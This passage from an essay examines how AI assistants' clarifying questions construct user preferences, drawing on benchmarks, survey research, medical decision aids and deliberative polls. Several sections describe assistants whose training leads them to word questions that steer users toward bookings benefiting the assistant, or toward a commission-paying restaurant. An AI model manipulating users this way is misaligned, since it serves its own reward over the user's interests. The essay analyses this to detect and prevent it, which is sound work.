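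*AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, gives its simulated users slightly more complicated preferences. Some first want something that isn't available and fall back on another choice when the assistant can't find it. Others have an unusual preference that comes up only during the conversation. But *AcCoRD* sets the fallback and the unusual preference in advance, so the assistant can't change what the user ends up wanting.

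This gap matters because developers use simulated users to both train and test assistants. Kim and colleagues report that their training method also helped real users discover what they wanted and left them more satisfied. They call for assistants that "explore and shape the problem and solutions with users". Satisfaction is weak evidence that the shaping went well, since a user who has come to want the wrong boots may be satisfied until they wear them on a long walk.

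A better benchmark could give each simulated user a purpose instead of a target. One user might have wide feet and plan to walk on wet rock, and the assistant's explanations would determine which features they asked for. The benchmark would then score how well the boots suited the user's feet and the terrain, so an assistant that talked the user into unsuitable boots would lose points. This would work for boots, tools or insurance, but less well for dinner, because the designer would have to define a good evening for a user who hasn't decided what that is.

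### A building code for preferences

Survey researchers faced the same problem decades before AI assistants. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argued that measuring preferences is often closer to building them than to uncovering them, and proposed a "building code" to prevent common faults. The code depends on what the measurement is for. An assistant used only to predict which restaurant a user would pick from a search page should probably keep that page's distractions, while one used to help the user choose well should remove them.

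Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, had already worked out such a method for a harder case, putting a price on damage to nature. Economists often did this by asking people how much they would pay to prevent the damage. Gregory and colleagues thought people care strongly about such things but don't have a money value for them in mind. In one experiment they describe, people compared deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as the standard loss, and the second group 0.89 times. The implied value of the same death was therefore $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. The two groups also agreed closely on how the causes of death compared with one another.

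Their method begins by finding out what matters to the people affected, instead of letting experts write the list. The analyst then scores each option on each item from 0 to 100, and people say how much weight each item deserves. An option's total is

total value = sum of (weight × score)

Applied to the two restaurants, with made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Weight | Quiet restaurant | Noisy restaurant |
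|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Price | 0.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Food | 0.2 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | | 62 | 46 |

The weight on price applies to the $15 difference between these two restaurants, not to money in general. If the difference were $50, the user should give price more weight. So if the assistant asks "How important is price to you?" without giving a range, it can't safely use the answer as a weight. Adding up the scores also assumes that the items are independent, which isn't true if, say, the user cares about quiet only when the food is good enough to linger over.

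The analyst checks the answers against one another. A user who says quiet matters twice as much as food, and food four times as much as parking, should agree that quiet matters eight times as much as parking. Finally, the analyst changes the weights to see whether the result holds. In the example, moving 0.08 of the weight from quiet to price ties the two restaurants at 54. If rewording a question could move the weights by more than that, the assistant shouldn't treat the quiet restaurant as a settled choice.

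"Every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited," Gregory and colleagues write, and they say they can't know exactly how theirs would. They defend it by pointing out that, unlike a single stated price, it leaves a record of each judgment that others can inspect. The method is slow and needs a skilled analyst, and as far as they knew, it had never been used to price environmental damage.

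Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, looked for a quicker method. They had 68 students choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one, on pages decorated with either dollar bills or clouds. Of those who saw dollar bills, 47% chose the cheaper backpack, compared with 11% of those who saw clouds. Other students first read a list of the ways backpacks vary, such as materials and padding thickness. Among them, dollar bills no longer made the cheaper backpack more popular, and only 7% of those who saw the bills chose it. Two further studies found that such lists also weakened framing and decoy effects, and a fourth found similar results when people wrote the lists themselves.

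Carlson and Bond assume that people have a true preference and that the list brings their choices closer to it. The backpack results don't establish that. The list mentioned that thick padding keeps the contents from jabbing the wearer and that exposed stitching can chafe, which might have pushed people towards comfort. A push like that can make answers more stable without bringing them closer to a true preference.

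### Evidence from medical decisions

The largest body of evidence on helping people form preferences comes from medicine. Patient decision aids, such as booklets or websites, describe the benefits and harms of each treatment or screening option and help patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, covers 209 randomised trials with nearly 108,000 participants.

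In the 21 trials that measured whether patients made an informed choice that matched their values, those who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so, a result rated as moderately certain in the review. Aids also raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and made patients less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half. Regret didn't differ between patients with and without aids, so there is no sign in these trials that aids cause or prevent choices people later regret.

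Much of this benefit may come from the information. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) looked separately at the exercises that help people clarify their values, such as rating what matters or listing pros and cons. These exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by a modest four percentage points, compared with no exercise or simple encouragement to reflect. The best results came from exercises that, like the method for pricing environmental damage, use people's ratings to calculate which option suits them.

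Judging a choice against the ratings a patient gave during the exercise risks circularity, because a patient who follows the calculation will appear to have chosen well even if the exercise distorted the ratings. How patients feel doesn't resolve this. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that such an exercise brought choices more into line with values, although patients felt no clearer about their values. An assistant that asks "Did that help you decide?" may therefore learn little about whether its questions helped.

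### Standards for acceptable influence

If a user had no settled preference beforehand, comparing the result with what they really wanted can't distinguish help from control. One alternative test is whether the user endorses the result on reflection. As the limits proposed by Kanwal and Tran illustrated, this test is too easy to pass if the assistant has already won the user over. A stricter test is whether the user still endorses the choice after learning how the assistant influenced it, including how else the assistant could have worded the question. The main attraction of this test is that the user remains the judge. But people in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they hadn't made, and few users would want such an explanation after every routine task, such as booking dinner.

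Another standard compares the assistant's influence with that of a fair discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material about some policies, discusses them in small groups and questions experts who disagree, and organisers measure opinions before and after. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose that an AI system's effect on people's views should resemble the effect of such a poll. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policies from four earlier polls, had most of them discuss the policies with one of six AI models and the rest talk to a model about travel, and then asked again.

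Across the 65 policy proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, which didn't happen in the group that talked about travel. The polls had also brought people's views closer together, but the AI conversations didn't. The spread of opinion increased slightly afterward, though not clearly more than in the travel group, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have matched what people wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

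One merit of the standard is that it lets people change their minds. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out that an assistant rewarded for leaving views unchanged might prevent users from changing them even when they want to. They also warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. Someone still has to choose the briefing material for a poll, so the standard isn't free of influence.

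It is hard to apply to a single user's dinner, because a poll gives the average opinion of a group, and two people can reasonably disagree about noise after the same discussion. Developers could still use the idea to check a question that the assistant often asks. They could show a sample of users full descriptions of both restaurants and both wordings of the question, and give them time to talk it over with their companions. If 50% of the sample chose the quiet restaurant but 70% of ordinary users did when the assistant asked its usual question, the developers would need to review the wording.

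The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a true preference altogether. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone shell, so that removing the errors would leave a consistent preference. The three co-authors see no good reason to expect this. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Perfect memory, attention and logic wouldn't be enough for this person to work out how much they like cake.

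In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes to protect people's opportunities instead. In his view, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are inconsistent. An assistant that followed his advice would focus less on which restaurant a torn user "really" prefers and more on whether they can still switch. It would show other restaurants, choose a booking with free cancellation and avoid saving one answer as a permanent preference.

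This approach is sensible for users who give conflicting answers, because nobody has to decide which answer is the true one. It is less helpful to a novice. Someone who doesn't know that boots come in different widths is formally free to buy wide ones but doesn't know to look for them. The approach also gives an assistant little guidance about what to book first, which is the task the user has handed over. And an assistant could keep every restaurant available while leading most users to the one that pays it a commission.

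### Why "no question is neutral" is a poor excuse

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a cafeteria to argue that some influence is unavoidable. The food has to be in some order, so whoever arranges it might as well choose the order that leaves customers better off by their own standards. A developer could make the same argument about clarifying questions, since every question has some wording and every list of options has a first item.

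Any wording of a question will influence some users' answers, but that doesn't mean the assistant should choose a wording for the answers it tends to produce. For example, it could list restaurants alphabetically or at random. Either order would influence some users, but nobody would have chosen it to send customers to a particular restaurant. Influence is aimed at an outcome when the assistant or its training selected the wording because of the answer it produces.

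This definition doesn't depend on conscious intent, so developers can test for it by switching which answer benefits the assistant. In the earlier example, the noisy restaurant had an online form that usually worked, and training on completed bookings favoured the question about putting up with noise. Developers could train a second copy in a simulation where the quiet restaurant has the form and the noisy one takes bookings by phone. If the second copy asks about paying more for quiet, the wording depends on what the assistant gains. If both copies ask the same question, the wording may still be biased, but the difference in booking success isn't the cause. Training two copies is expensive, so the test suits the developer of a widely used assistant better than a small company that builds on someone else's model.

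A question's wording can harm users even if nobody intended it to influence them. If it moves 40% of users to the same answer, those users are no better off for the effect being accidental. Developers should therefore measure accidental effects too, and reduce the large ones where they can do so with little effort.

An assistant may also have a good reason to favour one option. For example, the user may have told it that one guest is hard of hearing. It should then say, "I'd suggest the quiet place, because Priya may struggle to hear in the other one." The user can see this reason and disagree with it, whereas a leading question might produce the same booking without revealing the reason.

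### Better ways to ask, and what they cost

An assistant can start with an open question, such as "What would make Saturday a good evening?" The answer shows what comes to the user's mind before the assistant has suggested anything. Query theory gives a reason to ask this first, since people tend to find more support for the side they consider first. But typing an answer takes more effort than picking an option, and a novice may have little to say. If so, the assistant can explain how restaurants differ, for example in noise or price, ideally before it shows particular ones, so that the user can react to those differences before becoming attached to one place.

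Once the choice has narrowed, the question should state what the user would give up with each option. "Quiet at $45 or noisy at $30?" states both sides of the trade-off, while "Would you pay $15 more each for somewhere quiet?" invites agreement. Stating the trade-off can make a question longer to read, and it doesn't remove every effect of order or format.

Users also need a way to say they have no answer. The form in the sweater study is a good model because it let people answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. A user who is unsure may want help, while one who doesn't care wants the assistant to proceed. Some people will choose "I don't care" just to finish sooner, so the assistant needs a rule for these cases that it can't turn to its own advantage, such as taking the cheaper option or choosing at random. As with the counterfactual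 remedy of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer should set the rule in advance.

Varying the order of the options takes almost no effort, and it keeps the same restaurant from always benefiting from being listed first. It doesn't help the individual user who picks whatever comes first, so the assistant should store the order and wording along with the answer. "Chose quiet over noisy at a $15 difference, quiet listed first" is a more accurate record than "prefers quiet restaurants", and it lets a later assistant judge how far to rely on the answer.

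For more important decisions, the assistant can ask the question in two ways and show the user any conflict. Carlson and Bond note that earlier researchers recommended using several response scales and framings for similar reasons. Suppose, as before, that 40% of users say yes to whichever restaurant the assistant offers. Asking 100 users both versions would require 100 extra questions and reveal up to 40 conflicts, or fewer if people remembered their first answer and tried to be consistent. The assistant could say, "You'd pay more for quiet, but you'd also accept noise to save money, so this looks like a close call." That is more respectful than silently keeping the more convenient answer, but many users who only want a table would find it tiresome.

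Developers can reduce this burden by asking the second question only when the decision is hard to reverse or a small change in the weights would alter the result. They can also give different wordings to a random sample of users. This shows how much the wording matters overall without extra effort from users, but it doesn't identify which users the wording affects.

Finally, the user should be able to change the answer easily, by cancelling the booking and by viewing and deleting the stored preference, though restaurants may charge for flexible bookings and other guests need to know where they are going. An "Edit" button alone probably won't help much, since Zheng and colleagues found that people check advice less carefully after answering questions about it. The assistant could instead send a short reminder before the cancellation deadline that lists both restaurants with their prices and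 noise levels. It should do this only for decisions that matter, because users who get a reminder about every booking will soon stop reading them.
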